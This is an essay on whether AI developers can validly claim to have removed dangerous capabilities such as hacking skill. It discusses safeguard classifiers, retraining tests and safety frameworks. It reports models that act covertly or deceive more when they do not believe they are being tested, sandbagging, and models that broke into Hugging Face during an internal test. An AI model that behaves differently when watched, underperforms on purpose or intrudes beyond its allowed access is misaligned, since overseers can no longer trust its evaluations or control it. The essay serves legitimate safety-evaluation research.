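Someone who could test only the protected versions would have concluded that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at reproducing software flaws, when it was better. Turning on the classifiers lowered the score from 78.8% to 1.0% without changing the model's weights, so the capability was still there. Anthropic also exempts approved security professionals from some of the blocks, which restores the capability for them without retraining or a change of prompt.

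The safeguards had a smaller effect on another test, in which the model had to find an unknown flaw in open-source software and begin to exploit it. Opus 4.8 reached the second of five levels, where an attacker can write to memory that should be off limits, on 18.1% of the targets without safeguards and 4.9% with them.

The unprotected scores for Opus 4.8 suggest that an ability Anthropic had suppressed in Opus 4.7 may have returned. Full Firefox exploits became about seven times as common in six weeks. With software that prompted the models to keep trying, the average score rose from 3.66 to 5.45 on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. But the two models scored about the same on the test with unknown flaws. Anthropic may have stopped suppressing the ability, or Opus 4.8 may have improved at hacking because it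 had become better at programming. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing how the two models' training differed.

### Hacking ability without hacking practice

Anthropic described a different approach for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes any hacking skill the model has to general improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. All scores below are without safeguards.

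| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Unknown flaws, targets with any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Unknown flaws, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

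Opus 5 found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but was worse at turning them into exploits. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card, attributes this partly to Anthropic deliberately avoiding training on cyber tasks. Anthropic's own claim is slightly weaker: it said it did not deliberately train on them. A company that avoids such tasks has to find and remove them from its training data, while one that merely doesn't aim for hacking skill may leave in a good deal of relevant material. Mythos 5 may also be better at exploits for other reasons, and again there are no two models that differ only in this training to compare.

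The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative. Full Firefox exploits became about six times as common, although Anthropic had not set out to teach the model hacking. This is what one would expect from the theoretical argument. A developer can't rely on keeping hacking skill out of a model by leaving out the obvious hacking exercises, because the model may learn it from ordinary programming. Even if a reduction like the one in Opus 4.7 had removed some hacking skill, later training in programming might restore it.

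The AI Security Institute tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small company networks with weak security once it had a foothold inside. Anthropic is more reassuring in its own summary, where it says that Opus 5's cyber capabilities fall short of Mythos 5's. Opus 5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts. No model has yet completed a newer simulation with basic defences such as antivirus software, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model.

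The two assessments are compatible because they measure different things. The institute's simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get far into such a network through these weaknesses, without writing a new exploit for a modern browser. A model that is weaker at exploit writing may therefore be just as dangerous to a poorly protected company. If a developer trained a model until it failed a suite of mainly exploit-writing tasks, a company with reused passwords could infer little about its own risk from the low score.

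Anthropic uses a classifier to screen Opus 5's activations in every conversation. The classifier passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic now lets ordinary users search for flaws in source code, because programmers need to do this to secure their own work, but it still blocks the search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. The model itself retains the full capability, which is what allows Anthropic to give users part of it and withhold the rest by adjusting the filter.

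OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is another example. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

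A hacking test on the public version of Astra would therefore produce a low score for a model that OpenAI treats as extremely capable. OpenAI does not claim that training has removed the capability. Its safety case depends on refusals and filters keeping users from reaching the capability, and on nobody stealing the weights.

### The dispute about Claude 4

Developers publish more about how training affects results on tests of behaviour than on tests of capability. Behaviour tests measure propensity, such as whether a model tends to deceive users or help with harmful requests. They are relevant here because training can likewise make a model behave well on the test without making it behave well elsewhere.

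In 2025, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist criticised the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models on these grounds. Anthropic had tested successive snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. On nostalgebraist's reading, the company had in effect adjusted the model until it passed. If so, the procedure guaranteed a good final result whether or not the tests could detect a badly behaved model.

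Some of the card's authors replied that they had not trained the model on a fixed set of tests and had kept track of which tests informed the training.

This answers the charge that Anthropic taught the model the answers, but it doesn't entirely answer the objection about selection. A developer who sees a problem in a test, changes the training and tests again has still let the test shape the model, which makes a pass weaker evidence. Tests that didn't inform the training keep more of their value, so it's useful to record which ones did. But that record helps readers of a system card only if they can see which results come from tests that informed the training.

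Later system cards show that this kind of feedback is ordinary. In April 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 responded inappropriately in 22% of test cases about illegal drugs, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6, because it gave overly specific advice on taking drugs more safely. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did about 10 points better than Opus 4.7 in this category and that training would continue to focus on refining the model's judgement there. It is reasonable for a company to fix a problem that its tests found, but a better score on the same kind of test can't show how far the improvement extends. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Opus 4.8 still gave specific advice when it judged that the user would take the drug anyway.

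### What happened when Anthropic changed a test

Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm offer a rare look at how much a score depends on the version of the test. A language model plays a user in distress, the tested model replies, and another model judges whether it responded appropriately throughout. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced the simulated user and the judge with a newer model. The new simulated users were more persuasive and sophisticated, and the new judge was slightly stricter.

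| Model | Appropriate conversations, April | Appropriate conversations, May |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 54% |

The May figures are for the models without the standing instructions they get on Anthropic's website. Sonnet 4.6, the oldest of the three, had the lowest score in April and the highest in May.

The newer models' scores fell by about 40 points, while Sonnet 4.6's fell by only six. A harder test with a stricter judge would lower every model's score, but that wouldn't by itself explain the difference. The newer models may have improved in ways that suited the old test. Anthropic had already revised its scoring around problems it had found in Sonnet 4.6, such as waiting too long to mention a crisis line, and it credited part of Opus 4.7's progress to dealing with those problems.

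Another possible explanation is that the new judge gives lower scores for something the newer models do more often. Anthropic's reviewers had complained that Opus 4.7's replies in these conversations were too long. The samples are also small, but the margins of error, at most 14 points, are too small to explain drops of 38 and 40 points. The results therefore don't settle whether the newer models had learned behaviour specific to the test. They do show that a model's rank on a behavioural test can reverse when the developer changes the simulated users it talks to.

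### Training and the recognition of tests

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often said it suspected a test. The researchers also found that internal representations associated with fake or suspicious situations grew stronger during training. When they weakened these representations while the model was running, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

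This is direct evidence of test-specific behaviour, because the researchers kept the model's weights and the test scenario the same and changed only how strongly the model represented the situation as artificial. The evidence is imperfect, since interfering with a model's activations can have side effects and the representations may be linked to more than the suspicion of being tested. It is also evidence about the model's behaviour, and doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 hid any dangerous capability.

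OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research studied how training affects covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They wrote a set of principles against such actions and trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about the principles before acting. In more than 180 test situations that differed from those in the training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

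The situations were new to the model, so the result is good evidence that its good behaviour was not limited to the training examples. But the situations were still tests, and the model often recognised this in its written reasoning. The researchers found that it acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested than when it believed it wasn't, and they showed that the belief itself affected the behaviour.

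Because o3's behaviour depended partly on whether it thought it was being tested, the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness caused some of the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. If the trained model behaved well because it recognised nearly every test, covert actions could be much more common in ordinary use, but if it had absorbed the principles, they would be about as rare there as in the tests.

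The card for Opus 4.7 contains a similar finding. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to make test situations seem more real to it, and then looked for deception. According to 花叔's translation, this increased deception more than it had in earlier models, although deception was still rare. They suspected the cause was training the model to be honest in situations that were obviously artificial or looked like tests. Such training would reward a model equally whether it learned to be honest in general or only when a situation looks staged.

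Anthropic had not confirmed this explanation. The increase in deception is evidence that the model's honesty depended partly on how real the situation seemed, but the role of the training environments remains a hypothesis. Anthropic could test it by training two copies of a model, one in artificial situations and one in realistic ones, and comparing how much more each one deceives when a situation seems real. The cyber results also lack a control of this kind.

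Researchers often look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning. This is less reliable if training has shaped what the model writes there, because a model penalised for its written reasoning may learn to leave out the thought that it is being tested and still act on it. Because of a technical error, Anthropic exposed Opus 4.7's reasoning to the training signal in 7.8% of training episodes.

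Test awareness has remained a concern in the later models. Anthropic reported worrying signs of it in Opus 4.8, which also tended to think about how its answers would be graded, though the effects on behaviour seemed modest. In Opus 5, Anthropic found that awareness was still elevated but lower than in some other recent models. To make its tests harder to recognise, the company used its own code and material from real working sessions, and it thought it unlikely that awareness had seriously distorted its conclusions. Realistic tests are a better remedy than training the model to stop mentioning that it suspects a test, because that training would only remove the evidence of awareness.

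Anthropic also searched records of Opus 5's use for signs of sandbagging and found none. This is some evidence against deliberate underperformance, since a model that planned to underperform would be likely to leave traces in its reasoning or actions. The search is less informative about whether the model learned in training to give wrong answers. A model can do that without any plan, and its records may contain only ordinary mistakes, as Cedar's did in the auditing game.

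## What a claim of removal has to show, and what current rules ask for

To show that it has removed a capability, a developer needs low scores on a test suite and also has to rule out other explanations for those scores, which takes several different checks.

### Six checks

The developer starts by testing the model before and after the treatment. If it scored 27% before and 26% after, there was nothing to remove. Both rounds need the same questions, prompts and software, since Anthropic once raised a model's CyberGym score by seven points just by changing the testing software. The developer should also run a general exam both times, to check that the treatment didn't ruin the model's overall performance.

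A claim of removal next needs results on new questions written by people outside the training effort. These results can rule out that the model has only learned to fail the suite's own questions, or that the developer picked a variant that happened to score low. The writers should work from their own sources, because more questions from the papers behind WMDP, for example, would mostly cover what Li and colleagues' training had already targeted.

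Tasks in new formats, such as writing an essay or diagnosing a failed experiment, can show whether the model has only learned to fail multiple-choice questions, but open answers are harder to score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks with one-letter or one-word answers. Some of the models then also replied to harmful requests with single letters, and an automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers, especially after fine-tuning.

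Retraining a copy of the model can reveal broad suppression of the capability. The tester also has to retrain a control model that never had the capability, to rule out that the retraining taught the material from scratch. The control has to learn about as quickly as the treated model, which the tester can check by teaching both models invented facts that neither can have seen.

If the copy still scores low after retraining, the tester may not have tried hard enough. The developer should therefore state how many examples and training steps the testers used, at which learning rates, and how many hours experts worked. BECON resisted five passes through the harmful data but had failed by a hundred, so a claim that a model "resists retraining" means little without the amount of retraining tested. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks once set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.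 According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced that figure in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because specific methods can become outdated. That is a good reason not to set one number for every model, but a developer can still publish how much effort it put into testing each one.

Finally, someone who did not design the training should repeat the tests and choose some of the attacks. Otherwise, the developer could test only the attacks it had prepared for. That person also needs the training records to check whether the developer trained the model against the retraining test.

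### A model that fails the retraining test

Suppose again that cell biology were dangerous, and that a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of it. The developer also trained a control model in the same way, but on data without any cell biology. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Original model | Treated model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own multiple-choice questions | 80% | 27% | 26% |
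| New multiple-choice questions from outside biologists | 78% | 28% | 27% |
| Short essays and practical problems | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Multiple-choice questions on 200 facts, after retraining on 200 others | 81% | 73% | 31% |

The treated model's score on a general exam fell by only one point. In the first three rows of the table, it is nearly indistinguishable from the control, so it has not just learned to fail certain questions or a certain format. A developer who stopped at those results might well announce that the knowledge was gone.

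For the last row, the testers trained a copy of each model for 100 steps on 200 facts, then asked about 200 others that nobody could work out from the first group. The control reached 31%, which is all that a model without the knowledge could gain from this training. The treated model reached 73%. Measured against the control, the share of the knowledge that came back is

$$\frac{\text{treated}-\text{control}}{\text{original}-\text{control}}=\frac{73-31}{81-31}=0.84$$

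with all three scores taken after retraining. Most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

The developer may then claim that the model fails questions about cell biology in the formats tested, as long as users can only send it prompts. If the testers also spent 200 hours trying to bypass the block with prompts and failed, the developer can report that too. It can't claim to have removed the capability, and it should publish the 84% along with how little training was needed to reach it.

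Even the weaker claim covers only the tested version of the weights. Quantization and further training on ordinary text have both brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge in other models, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after either.

The developer also needs a different kind of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A developer can argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing (an "inability argument") or that safeguards reliably keep users from getting it to (a "control" argument). Once the retraining test has shown that the capability is still there, the developer can only make the control argument.

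### Who can change the weights

Whether a control argument is good enough depends on what an attacker can do to the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, broad suppression lowers the risk, provided it withstands determined prompting.

This protection depends on the weights staying private. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can, in principle, assess misuse if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or access to versions of the model without safety training. But they also say experts believe that determined state actors could already steal the weights of leading models. A thief would then have essentially the same advantages as the evaluators.

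Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without handing over the weights. They usually screen the training data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version since replaced, warned that tests of safeguards may be impossible to pass if a company releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

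If the weights are public or stolen, only resistance to retraining counts. The treated model in the example would then be about as dangerous as the original, since an attacker could restore most of its knowledge in 100 retraining steps. The budget also has to allow for future attacks, because nobody can recall published weights and attackers can keep trying new methods for years.

### Results before and after safeguards

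Outsiders can judge either kind of safety case only if developers publish the relevant results. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI propose that companies report two sets. "Pre-mitigation" results come from a version of the model that doesn't refuse anything, and estimate what someone could do after getting past every safeguard. "Post-mitigation" results come from the version that users get, with its refusals and filters.

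Test results from either the unrestricted or the released version of a model can mislead without results from the other. If the unrestricted version is dangerous but the released one reliably refuses dangerous requests, the company may be able to offer the model through an interface, but it shouldn't publish the weights. If the unrestricted version is harmless but the released one complies with dangerous requests, the company can probably release the model, but its safeguards are too weak for a more capable successor.

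Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what six companies had published about their models.

| Model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | only whether the model crossed set thresholds | none |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | none | yes, but no refusal rates |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | one sentence on weapons, which doesn't specify the version | the same sentence |
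| Alibaba Qwen2 | none | a brief test of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | none |

The developers' labels were also unreliable. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models in them still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute had mostly tested the versions with safeguards.

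Reporting has improved since then, at least at Anthropic, which published several of Opus 4.8's hacking scores with and without its classifiers. But the proposal can miss a capability that training has suppressed. It defines the unrestricted model as one that doesn't refuse, and Taylor and colleagues' auditing game showed that removing refusals doesn't necessarily restore a suppressed capability.

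Bowen and colleagues recognise that a company may train for safety and usefulness at the same time, leaving no earlier version without safeguards. They want such a company to build a "helpful-only" version for testing. If the company builds it from weights in which a capability is suppressed, that version will probably also score low on dangerous-capability tests. Their scheme would then class the model as lacking dangerous capabilities and, if it also refuses reliably, as likely to be safe even if its weights are public.

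In their case studies, Bowen and colleagues tested four released models on WMDP's chemistry questions, using 60% as a hypothetical highest acceptable score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, and both rarely complied with dangerous requests, so the paper suggests that they might be safe even with public weights. Bowen and colleagues don't present these results as definitive, and nothing indicates that anyone had trained either model to fail. The same scores from a model trained to fail would not support that conclusion. For a claim of removal, the "before" results have to come from before the training that lowered the capability.

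### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. To infer from a low score that an existing model is safe, a developer has to assume that it has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that its test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that it has brought out the model's full ability.

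Training against a test suite undermines the second of these, which holds only if a model that fails a test task also can't do the real one.

Barnett and Thiergart describe their list as incomplete. For a claim of removal, it needs at least one more entry, which is that the tests did not shape the training. A developer could justify this with a record of which tests it used, when, and for which decisions.

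### What the companies' frameworks and the EU Code require

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to requiring such checks. When the company tested a model thoroughly, it had to show that researchers with the resources of realistic attackers couldn't get useful results from it. It had to test versions without safety mechanisms that could hide a capability, such as training to refuse. It also had to do at least some basic fine-tuning, including to reduce refusals. But none of the policy's four criteria for thorough testing required keeping the tests out of training. The closest one required checking that the results came from the model's capabilities and not from problems with the test design.

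The version in force since July 2026 no longer contains these rules on elicitation and on testing without refusal training, and it has no rule on keeping tests out of training. Instead, it requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its capability evaluations, their results, its safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments. It still ran chemical and biological weapons tests on versions of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, but the policy doesn't require it to continue. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, the capability that Anthropic tried to reduce in that model.

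The policy provides for outside reviewers, who must understand how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic. But it requires a review only in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The public version of a report may omit details of training methods that readers would need to judge whether the tests had shaped the training. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model, so they may be unable to run a retraining test.

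OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" during development and before release. It defines sandbagging as responding to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it can use elicitation that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities. The definition covers a model whose capability is suppressed only during tests, but not one whose suppression makes it perform just as badly in ordinary use.

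These commitments may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which builds on the Preparedness Framework and relates OpenAI's practices to California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

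The EU's AI Act leaves many details to the Code. Bowen and colleagues quote its second draft, which called for developers to compare a model's assessed risk with and without safeguards, and to evaluate separately what the model can do and what it tends to do. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop these measures, so the Code may not now require them. Comparing risk with and without safeguards also wouldn't by itself reveal whether the tests had shaped the training. Article 92 of the Act may be more useful for that, because it lets the authorities evaluate a model themselves and, where necessary, obtain its source code.

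### The case against demanding more

All this testing is expensive, especially the control, because a developer would have to train a second large model without the dangerous material. Good elicitation also takes time that companies don't always have. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It finished one round three days late to improve the elicitation, then doubled the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work.

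The expense is a good reason not to demand all six checks for every model. It is a weaker reason to excuse a developer who claims to have removed a capability, because that developer could avoid most of the expense by claiming less. OpenAI, for example, treats GPT-6 Astra as highly capable at hacking and relies on safeguards, so it doesn't need a control model that never learned to hack.

The tests can also be dangerous. To run a retraining test, evaluators need correct answers to dangerous questions, and if the test succeeds, they have a model with the dangerous capability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test for which OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests. The Next Web reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Closer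 monitoring is now required for OpenAI's most capable training runs and adds about 20% to the computation. In August, a significant share of OpenAI's cyber-related research was still on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident shows that evaluators need much better containment when they work with unrestricted models. It is weaker evidence on whether retraining tests add to the danger. A developer that has suppressed a capability usually still has the original weights, so a retrained copy adds little to what it already has to protect. The objection is stronger for a model trained on filtered data, because retraining could create a capability that no earlier version had.

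The last objection is that no test can prove a capability absent, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, so if regulators demanded proof, no developer could ever claim removal. In *Declare and Justify*, they accept the harsher consequence that development should stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions, even though they think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well.

To assess misuse, evaluators only need to find what people could get out of the model. A developer can therefore make a limited claim that others can check, such as that specialists retrained the model on 300 million tokens of relevant text and it did no better than a control. Barnett and Thiergart don't think such a limited claim works for a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator could bring out.
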